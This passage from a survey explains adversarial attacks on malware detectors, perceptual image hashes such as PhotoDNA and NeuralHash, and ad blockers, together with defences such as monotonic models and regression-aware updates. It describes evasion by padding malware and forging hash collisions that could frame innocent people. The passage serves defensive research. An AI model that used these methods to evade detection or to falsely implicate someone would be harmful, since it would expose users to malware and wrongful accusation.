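Attackers can also remove or hide suspicious features. Rewriting the malware takes effort, but packing is common. It compresses or encrypts a program so that its contents are unreadable until it runs. Fleshman and colleagues leave packed files to dynamic analysis, which runs a program and records what it does. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same constraint to these records, so that extra harmless-looking activity can't lower the score.

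Adding content can reduce some features. If a detector measures what proportion of a file's bytes have a certain value, an attacker can lower that proportion by adding other bytes. A similar effect explains the 0.6% of files that evaded the constrained MalConv. MalConv fills the unused space after a short file with a special marker, and because malware in the training data was shorter on average, the network learned to associate the marker weakly with malware. Longer files contain fewer markers, so adding even random bytes could lower the score. *Mal2GCN* (2021) identifies a more general problem with MalConv, which first converts each byte into a list of numbers. This step prevents the network from being truly monotonic even when all its weights are non-negative. The paper also reports that other researchers have since evaded the constrained version by adding content to files.

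A monotonic constraint can therefore make a detector both easier to evade and worse at detecting unmodified malware if the features don't suit it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tested neural networks on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features of Windows programs that includes many proportions. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. The ordinary network resisted every attack on 82.0% of the files, and the monotonic network on only 71.5%. The monotonic network was also worse at distinguishing unmodified malware from harmless files, with an AUC of 87.4% compared with 91.6%.

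Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that attackers can't easily lower. With these features, both networks resisted every attack, but the AUC was 89.9% for the ordinary network and 69.0% for the monotonic one. The constraint lowered AUC by more than 20 points without adding any measured protection, though it did add a guarantee against future attacks that only raise those features.

Another approach was to keep only the EMBER features that a sample of attacks had never lowered. A random forest trained on these features without the monotonic constraint resisted all the attacks, and its AUC fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%. But because this detector isn't monotonic, an attack that adds content in a new way might still get through.

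### Lowering the cost

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any detector that fully resists a given set of changes can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier of suitably transformed features. So if an accurate and robust detector exists, an equally accurate monotonic one does too, but the proof doesn't give a method for finding those features.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, made progress on this problem for Android. Their detector, MalSets, uses a text-encoding model and a small neural network to turn each feature $s$ of an app into 200 numbers, $\phi_1(s)$ to $\phi_{200}(s)$. For each position in these lists, it keeps only the highest value found among the app's features, then adds up the results:

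$$f(S)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j \max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s), \qquad w_j\ge 0$$

Here $S$ is the set of features in the app, and the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ are learned in training. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score can't fall if the weights are non-negative. Nothing else has to be constrained, so the network can freely learn how to represent each feature.

MalSets can also use features that first appear after training. Many Android detectors recognise only a fixed list of features, such as the 10,000 most useful ones in the training data. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. With a fixed list, a monotonic detector can't flag some malware without also flagging a harmless app that has all of the malware's listed features. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this affects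 32% of malware when the list has 10,000 features, 14% when it has 100,000, and 3% when the detector can use every feature.

The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table gives F1 scores on unmodified apps and the share of initially detected malware that evaded detection under the strongest attack.

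| Detector | F1 score | Malware that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% |
| Boosted trees, monotonic | 23.9% | 0% |
| DeepDrebin neural network | 37.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, constraint on output layer only | 17.5% | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, constraint on every layer | 13.1% | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

Constraining only DeepDrebin's output layer reduced its score by 20 points and stopped no attacks, because added features could still lower the values that reached that layer. MalSets performed about as well on unmodified apps as the ordinary boosted trees and DeepDrebin, but almost 10 points worse than its unconstrained version.

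Regular updates can reduce the benefit of the constraint. In another test, the attacker altered every malicious app, and the apps that analysts labelled each month included some of the altered ones. The unconstrained version of MalSets learned from these and scored 36.7%, less than two points below the constrained version. When the attacker disguised the apps well enough that they weren't selected for labelling, the unconstrained version's score fell to 30.3%, while the constrained version scored 38.4%.

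### One layer or a replacement

A defender can run a monotonic detector alongside an ordinary one and flag a file if either detector flags it. A second detector normally adds false alarms, so Incer and colleagues used stricter thresholds to keep the combined false-alarm rate near 1%. The table gives averages over their five test dates. The last column shows how much malware each option is sure to catch even if the attacker adds features to every file.

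| Detector | False alarm rate | Unmodified malware detected | Guaranteed detection under padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 74.6% | None |
| Monotonic | 1.0% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| Both | 1.0% | 75.2% | 56.0% |

Together, the two detectors caught as much unmodified malware as the ordinary detector alone, and padding could not hide about three-quarters of that malware. Fleshman and colleagues suggest instead that the defender switch to the constrained model when an attack seems to be under way. Running both all the time is safer because nobody has to recognise the attack first.

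Replacing the ordinary detector with the monotonic one makes sense only if padding is common. If padding always defeats the ordinary detector, the monotonic one catches more malware overall once more than 17% of malware is padded. If padding works only half the time, as in Cylance's tests, that threshold rises to 34%. Even if padding always works, using both detectors together catches more than the monotonic one alone until about 69% of malware is padded. For most defenders, a monotonic detector is therefore probably more useful alongside the ordinary one than as a replacement.

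Microsoft's Defender antivirus uses monotonic models in this way. Microsoft deployed the first ones in late 2018, after reading Incer and colleagues' paper, and later had three in use. Microsoft says they catch less malware overall than the ordinary models, but one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches. Microsoft gives no false alarm rate, so it's unclear how many harmless files that model blocks.

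Defender's models also run in the cloud, where Microsoft can see attackers testing their malware. Cylance shipped its model with the product, which let Skylight test files in private.

Microsoft combines its models with a stacked ensemble, a further model that learns how much weight to give each one's output. This may not preserve the monotonic models' guarantee. If the ensemble lets an ordinary model's "harmless" output outweigh a monotonic model's "malicious" one, an attacker may still succeed by padding a file until the ordinary models classify it as harmless with enough confidence. Incer and colleagues avoid this problem by flagging a file if either detector does, so the ordinary detector cannot cancel the monotonic detector's alarm.

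## Updating a deployed malware detector

When a company hardens a malware detector that its customers already use, the new version may miss malware that the old one caught, even if it is more accurate or more robust on average. Software engineers call this a regression.

Malware detectors need frequent updates because malware changes quickly. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 450,000 new malware samples a day from the AV-TEST Institute, which tests antivirus products. At that volume, retraining on every file collected soon becomes impractical, but a detector trained only on the newest files forgets what it learned from older ones. Continual learning is a compromise in which the developer trains mainly on new data and limits the forgetting, for example by mixing in some old files.

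### A higher average with new gaps

Suppose a company tests two versions of a detector on the same 1,000 malicious files, in an invented example:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version missed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The detection rate rises from 90% to 93%, but customers lose protection against 40 files. Researchers call these 40 negative flips and the 70 newly caught files positive flips. The change in the detection rate is the difference between the two:

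$$D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}} = \frac{70}{1{,}000} - \frac{40}{1{,}000} = 3\%$$

An update with 10 negative flips and 40 positive ones would give the same improvement, so you can't tell from the average how many files the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

The test also counts each file once, no matter how many customers encounter it. If each of the 40 files the update no longer catches reaches 50 customers a month, and each of the 70 it newly catches reaches 10, the update stops 700 infections a month and lets in 2,000. There is reason to expect old malware to stay in circulation on Android, where, according to Ghiani and colleagues, a fairly small number of families dominate for years and keep producing new variants.

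Antivirus products also use signatures, which match known malicious files. A signature can still block an exact copy of a file that the updated detector misses, but may fail if the file is slightly modified. An attacker could therefore keep a stock of blocked malware and try lightly modified copies after each update. In the example, the new version misses 4.4% of the files that the old one caught. An attacker who tried 50 such files would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one through if the detector's errors were independent, and less if they were correlated.

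Regressions also occur on harmless software when an update blocks a program that the old version allowed. A fair count of regressions requires comparing the versions at the same false alarm rate and counting malicious and harmless files separately.

### Regressions on ordinary malware

Ghiani and colleagues measured regressions on three collections of Android apps, with five continual learning methods and four detectors. After an update, up to 3–6% of malware went from detected to missed. This could happen even when the method prevented forgetting on average.

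To reduce these losses, they used positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues had introduced for image classifiers in 2021. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when the new model's outputs differ from the old model's:

$$\min_f \sum_i \Big[ L(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda\, w_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x_i)-f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\|^2 \Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight $w_i$ is larger for files that the old model classified correctly, so the new model is penalized more for departing from the old one's correct answers than for correcting its mistakes. This roughly halved regressions at best, while detection stayed competitive in most cases. The experiments did not include adversarial examples.

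*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a more recent paper on image classifiers, argues that smaller margins let slight shifts in the model overturn answers that used to be correct. A margin is the gap between the score of the right class and that of a rival class. The paper's method preserves these margins during an update, and it reduced negative flips on two standard image datasets without lowering overall accuracy.

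### Regressions in robustness

An update can also make a detector newly vulnerable to adversarial versions of an input, even if it still classifies the original correctly. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call this a robustness negative flip. They count one when an attack finds a change to the input that fools the new model but finds none that fools the old one. Because the attack searches separately against each model, some flips may be counted only because it missed a weakness in the old model.

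The experiments covered seven hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Whenever a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the test images became newly vulnerable. One replacement cut the error rate under attack from 44.2% to 40.7% but made 5.4% of images newly vulnerable. The error rate on unmodified images barely changed, from 12.97% to 12.89%, but the new model misclassified 4.1% of images that the old one had classified correctly, and corrected the old model's mistakes on a similar share.

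Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts from the new, more robust model and fine-tunes it. For each training picture $x_i$, an attack looks for the permitted version $x'$ that maximises a combined loss, and the training then adjusts the model to reduce it:

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{x'} \Big[ \gamma L(y_i,f(x')) + \alpha\, d(f,f_{\text{src}}) + \beta\, \mathbb{1}_{\text{old}}(x')\, d(f,f_{\text{old}}) \Big]$$

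The distance $d$ is half the squared difference between two models' outputs on $x'$, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1. The $\gamma$ term rewards correct answers under attack. The $\alpha$ term keeps the model close to $f_{\text{src}}$, the robust model it started from. The $\beta$ term keeps it close to the old model, but only where the old model was right, which is where the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{old}}(x')$ equals 1. The $\beta$ term covers both kinds of regression because the permitted versions of a picture include the unmodified one.

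Angioni and colleagues compared this method with simple replacement, positive-congruent training and a version of positive-congruent training that uses adversarial examples. They chose ten updates in which the new model was more accurate and more robust on average, but at least 3% of pictures became vulnerable. The table gives averages over these ten updates, calculated from the published results.

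| Update method | Error, unmodified | Newly misclassified | Error under attack | Newly vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Positive-congruent | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Positive-congruent, adversarial | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

The new method cut regressions on unmodified pictures by about a third, with little change in robustness. It reduced regressions in robustness by an average of only 0.18 percentage points, or about four of the 2,000 test pictures, and in three of the ten updates more pictures became vulnerable than with simple replacement.

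The failure of positive-congruent training matters more to a defender. The method caused the fewest regressions on unmodified pictures, but more than tripled the number of newly vulnerable ones. It trains only on unmodified pictures, so the model can lose its earlier hardening. In one update, the error rate under attack rose from 41% to 84%. Ghiani and colleagues used the same penalty to protect malware detectors from regressions. If it has the same effect on a hardened detector, a company could keep detecting familiar malware but lose its protection against disguised malware. Neither group tested this, and Angioni and colleagues left malware to future work.

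They also proved that, as the training data grow, a model trained with such a penalty converges at the usual rate to the best model that meets the constraint. The proof doesn't bound the number of regressions a particular update will cause.

### Adding a scanner instead of replacing the detector

Kozák and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, avoid regressions on malware by keeping the old detector and adding a second model, EXE-scanner, to catch adversarial programs. Any file the original detector flags stays flagged. If the original detector classifies a file as harmless, EXE-scanner checks it too and can flag it.

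Suppose the original detector has detection rate $D_0$ and false alarm rate $F_0$. Of the files it passes as harmless, the scanner flags a share $s$ of the malicious ones and a share $q$ of the harmless ones. Together they have the rates

$$D = D_0 + (1-D_0)s, \qquad F = F_0 + (1-F_0)q$$

As with Incer and colleagues' paired detectors, a file is flagged if either model flags it. The combination therefore catches every file that the original detector caught, even if the add-on scanner is poor. Retraining and fine-tuning change the original model, so they can't guarantee this. Kozák and colleagues found that existing hardening methods caused regressions, while the add-on gave comparable protection without them.

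The scanner can only add false alarms, though. If the original detector flags 0.1% of harmless files and the scanner flags 0.5% of those that remain, the combined rate is about 0.6%, six times the original rate. To return to 0.1%, the company would have to make both models flag fewer files. The original detector would then miss some malware it used to catch, so regressions could return. The guarantee therefore holds only if the scanner has a very low false alarm rate or the company accepts more false alarms.

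Drift also limits how long a company can go without retraining the original detector. When the company does retrain it on newer malware, that update can cause regressions like any other. The add-on mainly lets the company respond to a new evasion technique without retraining everything at once.

### The cost in speed

Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because it runs an attack on each batch of data. For a neural network, each step of the attack takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a $K$-step attack takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation. A seven-step attack requires about eight times as much, while a single-step attack, like the one Angioni and colleagues used in training, requires only twice as much.

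Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a much higher estimate. Citing the 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, they write that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as standard training, and that regular retraining amplifies the burden. By the count above, a hundredfold increase would need an attack of about 99 steps or another source of computation, such as a larger network, so their range is better read as a warning about computationally demanding cases than as a typical figure.

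For malware, the slowest step can be making the altered programs. Bostani and colleagues report 200 seconds per example for an attack that rebuilds the app. At that rate, a single machine would take about 231 days to alter 100,000 files once. At one second each, it would take 28 hours. Many machines can share the work, but full adversarial training repeats it as the model changes.

Bostani and colleagues distinguish this from adversarial retraining, which adds adversarial examples to the original training data. In Kozák and colleagues' experiments, full adversarial retraining took 1,374 seconds, only 20% longer than the baseline's 1,144 seconds. Those times probably exclude generating the adversarial programs.

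Training on a lower-effort version of an attack can also save time. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Bauer and colleagues (2023) found that this usually made detectors more robust to the full version too. In the best case, adversarial training cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%.

Testing also takes a lot of computation, because each new version needs fresh attacks to measure its robustness. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed measures that help predict which detector in a group will be the most robust, and used them to find the best one with about 20–50% of the computation otherwise required. The paper also discusses greedy training, which is faster because it uses no adversarial examples, but which earlier work had found far less effective.

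If a team has a fixed amount of compute and hardens the detector at every update, the extra training means fewer updates. Suppose detection falls by $r$ percentage points a month after each update, and the team has enough compute for an update without hardening every $T$ months. The average loss from drift is then $rT/2$ percentage points. If hardening multiplies the compute per update by $m$, the team can update only every $mT$ months, and the average loss becomes $rmT/2$.

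If a detector declines by two points a month and the team updates it monthly, the average loss is one point. If hardening makes training take eight times as long, the team can update only every eight months, and the average loss is eight points. In Kozák and colleagues' experiments, hardening made training take 1.2 times as long, which would make the average loss 1.2 points. The harm therefore depends heavily on how the team hardens its detector.

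The claim that hardening leads companies to update less often is an inference from two kinds of evidence. These studies measured how much computation training takes, but they did not give two teams the same budget and compare how well their detectors kept up. Other studies measured drift. In McFadden and colleagues' experiments, for example, monthly updates almost doubled the three-year F1 score of unhardened detectors. The inference fails if something other than computation limits the schedule, for instance if analysts need more time to label new files than the machines need to train on them.

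Raff and colleagues add that frequent retraining is itself a defence, because an attack built against one version may stop working on the next. They point to experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. But those experiments did not measure how quickly retraining a malware detector makes old attacks obsolete. Retraining also gives attackers new opportunities, since each version may miss malware the previous one caught. A company can check for this before release by running the new version on recent malware that the old one detected, including adversarial samples, and examining every file it misses.

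## Image matching and ad blocking, where false alarms serve the attacker

In the cases so far, extra false alarms helped an attacker only if the defender reacted to them, for instance by raising the threshold. Other attackers benefit from false alarms directly. If a photo-scanning system flags harmless pictures as illegal, someone can use it to cast suspicion on an innocent person. If an ad blocker hides an ordinary part of a web page, the site's publisher can detect the ad blocker. Flagging a wider range of inputs to make such a system harder to evade may make these attacks easier.

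### Matching images by fingerprint

A perceptual hash function reduces an image to a short fingerprint that changes only slightly when the image does. A company looking for known child abuse images compares the fingerprint of each new image with a list of fingerprints of illegal ones. It flags an image $x$ if, for any listed image $x_i$,

$$d(h(x), h(x_i)) \le T$$

where $h$ is the hash function, $d$ is a distance, often the number of bits that differ, and $T$ is the largest distance that counts as a match. If the company accepted only exact matches, a resized copy would usually get through. A larger $T$ catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images. Raising $T$ therefore has the opposite effect to raising a malware detector's score threshold.

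The most widely used system is PhotoDNA. Microsoft developed it in 2009, and more than 150 organisations use it. Steinebach (2024) found that it still recognised images after ordinary compression but was less robust to cropping.

### What a wider net would flag

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) studied client-side scanning, in which a messaging app checks images on the user's phone before encrypting them. This lets an attacker run the check privately and see how each change to an image affects its hash. The paper tested five hash functions, including the open-source pHash and Facebook's PDQ.

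They built a list of 100,000 photographs, tried to alter 1,000 of them without changing what they showed, and ran this experiment ten times. An altered image escaped detection if its fingerprint was more than $T$ away from the original's. For four of the five hash functions, all 10,000 images escaped at each of three values of $T$. For the fifth, aHash, all but one did.

Widening the net would have flagged enormous numbers of harmless images. If people share $V$ images a day, a share $\pi$ of them illegal, and the system flags a share $F$ of the harmless ones, the number of false alarms is

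$$V(1-\pi)F$$

Jain and colleagues took $V$ to be 4.5 billion, the number of images shared daily on WhatsApp in 2017, and assumed that one image in 10,000 was illegal, which gives 450,000 illegal images a day and about 4.4996 billion harmless ones. At its largest distance, pHash flagged 73.0% of harmless images, which would be about 3.3 billion a day. The table gives the estimates for all five functions, and its last column shows how many altered images escaped detection at the largest distance with changes too small to notice.

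| Hash function | False alarms a day, smallest $T$ | Middle $T$ | Largest $T$ | Escaped unnoticeably at largest $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion | 73.4% |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion | 83.5% |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion | 86.8% |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million | 95.3% |
| pHash, without rounding to bits | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million | 100% |

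Even if PDQ caught all 450,000 illegal images at its smallest distance, only 31% of its alarms would be real. At the largest distance, that share would fall to about one in 3,600. Jain and colleagues expected companies to use something like the smallest distance, and included the largest to test the attack under harder conditions.

The version of pHash without rounding shows why widening the net is such a poor bargain. Its main step multiplies the image, written as a list of numbers, by a matrix $A$ whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Multiplying by such a matrix never makes a change longer, so for any change $\delta$,

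$$\|A(x+\delta)-Ax\| = \|A\delta\| \le \|\delta\|$$

The attacker has to change the image by at least $T$ to move the fingerprint by $T$. Jain and colleagues proved that a change of exactly $T$ can be enough if every pixel stays within the permitted range. Raising $T$ from 0.6 to 1.6 therefore makes the smallest sufficient change 2.7 times as large, but it also produces about 37 times as many false alarms.

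Combining a long list with a large matching distance catches many altered images, but mostly by accident. An altered image that no longer matches its own fingerprint may match another image's. With a list of 500,000 images and the largest distance, only 3.4% of altered images got past pHash and 23.4% past PDQ. But pHash flagged 73% of harmless images even with the shorter list. At an equal false alarm rate, most of this accidental protection would disappear.

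Longer lists also make the trade-off worse, because each harmless image has more chances to match something. When the list grew from 100,000 to 500,000 images, PDQ's false alarm rate at the smallest distance rose from about 0.02% to 0.11%, and the higher rate would mean 5 million false alarms a day. The main US clearing house for such material reported a list of 47.2 million entries. If the rate kept growing in proportion, about a tenth of harmless images would match. This extrapolation is crude because many entries may be near-copies of one another. Still, a company with a long list would need a smaller $T$ and so would miss more altered copies.

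### Harmless images that match

Two images collide if they look different but their fingerprints match. An attacker can create a collision by altering a harmless image until its fingerprint matches a listed image's. If the attacker sends the altered image to someone who saves it, the scanner flags that person's account.

In 2021, Apple proposed checking photographs on people's devices before they uploaded them to iCloud. The check used NeuralHash, a neural network that produces a 96-bit fingerprint of an image. Because the network was on the phone, someone was able to extract and publish it. According to *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022), Struppek and colleagues then showed that small alterations could hide an image from NeuralHash or give it the same fingerprint as another image. Even ordinary edits such as cropping or rotation could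 help an image escape detection. Apple withdrew the proposal after criticism over privacy and security.

NeuralHash could thus miss edited copies of an image and also match forged ones. Accepting near matches as well as exact ones would catch more edited copies, but it would also make false matches easier to forge.

Collisions also happen without an attacker. For *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used NeuralHash to hash 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. If the 96 bits of a NeuralHash fingerprint were independent and evenly balanced, the first collision would be expected after about $2^{48}$ images, or 280 trillion. It came after about 70,000, and the full set produced 12. For faces, many of the bits were unbalanced or correlated, so the fingerprints varied less than their length suggests. An equally large set of pictures without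 people produced no collisions. Jain and colleagues had removed pictures of faces from their data, so their false alarm rates may be too low for family photographs.

The same faces show the trade for PhotoDNA. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had identified at least 4,629 duplicates or very similar pictures that ought to match:

| Matching distance | Similar pictures missed | Collisions between different pictures |
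|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.1% | 1 |
| 175 | 17.8% | 32 |

Using the larger distance produced 294 more true matches and 31 more false ones. A real service checks far more harmless images than illegal ones, so false matches could make up a larger share of its results.

A European Commission report puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel argue that their results contradict this by many orders of magnitude. Whether they do depends on whether the figure is per comparison or per photograph. The 202,599 pictures form about 20.5 billion pairs, so one collision at a distance of 150 is a rate of roughly 1 in 20 billion comparisons, which is close to the official figure and too small a sample to refute it. But PhotoDNA compares each photograph with a whole list. At the same rate per comparison, a new portrait checked against a million listed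 faces would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a false match. At a distance of 175, the chance would be about 1 in 640. If the official figure is per photograph checked against a long list, it looks far too optimistic for faces.

Celebrity portraits are unusually alike, which may exaggerate the problem. Nobody has repeated the test on the illegal images. Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results.

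### Ad blockers that look at the page

Most ad blockers use lists of web addresses and snippets of page code, so publishers can evade them by changing the addresses or code. A perceptual ad blocker instead recognises advertisements by their appearance. Its designers hoped this would stop publishers from evading ad blockers, because a publisher can't easily change how an advertisement looks without spoiling it.

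In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) tested seven such detectors on ten news websites. Some looked for the AdChoices logo, which many advertisements carry. Others examined the advertisement itself or a screenshot of the whole page. The table shows their errors on unmodified content and how often altering the content got advertisements past them.

| Detector | What it looks for | Harmless items flagged | Ads or labels missed | Evasion success |
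|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | AdChoices logo | 3 of 824 | 3 of 41 | 100% |
| SIFT, which matches edges and corners | AdChoices logo with text | 2 of 824 | 0 of 17 | 100% |
| Text recognition | The word "AdChoices" | 0 of 824 | 1 of 17 | 100% |
| Object detector | Logo inside a frame of the page | 0 of 20 | 5 of 29 | 100% |
| Image classifier by Hussain and colleagues | Advertisement in a frame | 0 of 20 | 21 of 39 | 100% |
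| Percival, built into a browser | Large advertisement in a frame | 2 of 7 | 3 of 33 | 100% |
| Object detector | Advertisements in a screenshot | 2 in total | 6 of 30 | 95–100% |

The counts on unmodified content are too small to rank the detectors, but the evasion results leave little doubt that all seven were easy to fool. The screenshot detector imitated Sentinel, a project by the makers of Adblock Plus. A publisher could fool it by adding the same nearly transparent pattern to any page, without knowing which advertisements would appear there.

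Tramèr and colleagues also caused false alarms. A small footer made the screenshot detector flag something harmless on 19 of 20 pages, and a less noticeable pattern in the page header worked on every page they tested from one publisher.

A publisher gains from both kinds of error. When the blocker misses an advertisement, the publisher earns money from it. When the blocker hides harmless bait, a script on the page detects that the bait is gone, and the site can then ask the visitor to switch the blocker off or refuse to show the page. In 2018, about 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites already used bait to detect ordinary ad blockers. False alarms can also make a blocker unpleasant to use. Facebook put hidden advertising labels in ordinary posts so that blockers would hide posts people wanted to read.

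Other people can exploit false alarms too. In a demonstration, one Facebook user's picture made the screenshot detector mark another user's post as an advertisement. The detector processes the whole screenshot at once, so a change in one part can affect how it classifies another.

A publisher benefits from false alarms only if it can observe or exploit them. Tramèr and colleagues also fooled AdblockRadio, which listens for advertisements in radio streams, by adding almost inaudible noise. A radio station can't run a script on the listener's device to see whether the blocker reacted, so it has little reason to trigger false alarms deliberately.

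These attacks fit the small-perturbation model that Gilmer and colleagues had criticised as unrealistic, because an ad network wants to show a particular advertisement and can't keep trying different ones until the blocker misses one, and a publisher doesn't want to spoil its own pages. But the usual norms for measuring perturbations were still a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Average hashing resisted small changes to pixel values but failed when the attacker added up to three transparent rows and columns around the logo, even though the logo looked exactly the same on the page.

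### Why fixing one error can worsen the other

To resist evasion, a detector has to give the same answer for many versions of an input. The more versions it treats as the same, the easier it is for an attacker to find a harmless one that it flags.

Average hashing provides a simple example. It shrinks an image and records a 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others. Take an image with only four pixels, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

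| Image | Pixel values | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Strong black-and-white pattern | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 1010 |
| Almost uniform grey | 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 | 1010 |

The fingerprint ignores contrast, so fading a logo doesn't hide it. For the same reason, a patch that looks blank to a person can have the same fingerprint as the logo. Tramèr and colleagues call false alarms against average hashing trivial to create. Tramèr's later work on edited digits found a similar weakness in hardened image classifiers, whose output stayed the same even when the edit had changed the correct label.

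Adversarial training has the same problem. Al-Dujaili and colleagues could leave harmless software unaltered in training, but a publisher has a reason to make harmless content look like an advertisement. If the defender trains only on altered advertisements, the detector learns to flag more patterns, some of which publishers could use in harmless content to trigger false alarms. If the defender also trains on such content labelled harmless, the detector must tell two kinds of deceptive input apart, and publishers can keep creating new examples of both. Tramèr and colleagues expected robustness to false alarms to be even harder to achieve than robustness to evasion, but they did not train a hardened ad blocker to measure the trade-off.

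An ad blocker also can't decide whether to hide an image just by detecting that someone has tampered with it. The image could be an advertisement altered to look harmless, which the blocker should hide, or harmless content altered to look like an advertisement, which it should show.

### Second checks and secret functions

A second hash function can reduce either missed matches or false alarms, depending on how the company combines the results. In this invented example, each function catches 95% of unmodified copies of listed images and flags 0.1% of harmless images, and their errors are independent.

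| Rule | Copies caught | Harmless images flagged | To evade, fool | To force a false alarm, fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either matches | 99.75% | About 0.2% | Both | Either |
| Flag only if both match | 90.25% | 0.0001% | Either | Both |

Flagging an image when either of two functions finds a match makes evasion harder, but it gives someone who wants false alarms two targets to choose from. Requiring both to match makes false alarms harder to cause and evasion easier. Real functions also tend to fail on the same inputs. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a change that confuses one perceptual hash is likely to confuse many others. Some of Tramèr and colleagues' altered logos fooled both text recognition and SIFT, although they were designed to fool only one.

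Apple planned a different safeguard, which was to investigate an account only after about 30 matches and then run further checks. It claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion a year. Requiring many matches is very effective against accidental matches that are independent of each other. If each harmless photograph had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, someone with 10,000 photographs would average 0.01 matches and would almost never reach 30. Accidental matches may not be independent, though, since people take many similar pictures of the same face. And an attacker who can forge one match can forge 30, so the rule makes framing someone more work but doesn't prevent it.

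The rule also makes it easier for an offender to avoid detection. Jain and colleagues compared an innocent person who sends 1,000 harmless images with an offender who sends 900 harmless images and 100 illegal ones. If the system flags a share $F$ of harmless images and a share $D$ of illegal ones, it flags on average $1{,}000F$ images from the innocent person and $900F+100D$ from the offender. For unaltered illegal images, $D$ is close to 1, so the offender gets about 100 matches and easily passes Apple's limit. If the offender alters the illegal images, $D$ falls to about the same level as $F$, and both people get about the same number of matches. With PDQ's smallest distance, that number is about 0.2 on average.

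Human reviewers can dismiss a forged match if the picture is plainly harmless. Review before any penalty protects the person whose account the system flagged, but it requires somebody to look at their private photograph. At ten seconds per image, reviewing a million false alarms a day would occupy about 350 people working eight-hour shifts, and reviewing 1.6 billion would occupy more than 550,000. An attacker could also circulate forged matches to keep reviewers busy.

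Existing services rely on review and appeals. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals, which Meta reported for 2024. They note that appeals can take a long time, during which people may lose access to their accounts. Meta's figure covers the whole process, including human checks, so it can't be compared directly with a hash function's error rate.

Keeping the hash function secret makes attacks harder to prepare, but an attacker may not need to know how it works. *Bugs in our Pockets* describes attackers evading a scanner on a company's own servers with only limited queries. Jain and colleagues considered hashing a secret set of image features. They doubted this would stop an attacker who could still observe fingerprints, and they expected it to make matching less reliable because the standard features are the most informative.

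PhotoDNA's secrecy has largely failed. Microsoft never published the algorithm, but leaked code lets anyone compute its fingerprints. In March 2026, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel gave the first mathematical description of a function whose fingerprints were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images (*White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*). With it, they could make an image evade detection or force a match in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. Earlier attacks had taken hours on several machines and produced only near matches.

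Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, finding PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash significantly robust. Their tests came before the mathematical description of PhotoDNA, so they provide little evidence about robustness to an attacker who has it.

A longer fingerprint might distinguish images better and allow a wider matching distance, but it also reveals more about the picture. Deryck and colleagues have already recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA's fingerprints. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents a way to strengthen neural-network hashes against evasion without retraining the networks. It leaves stronger collision-based attacks to future work, so a company would still need to test whether the defence makes false matches easier to force.

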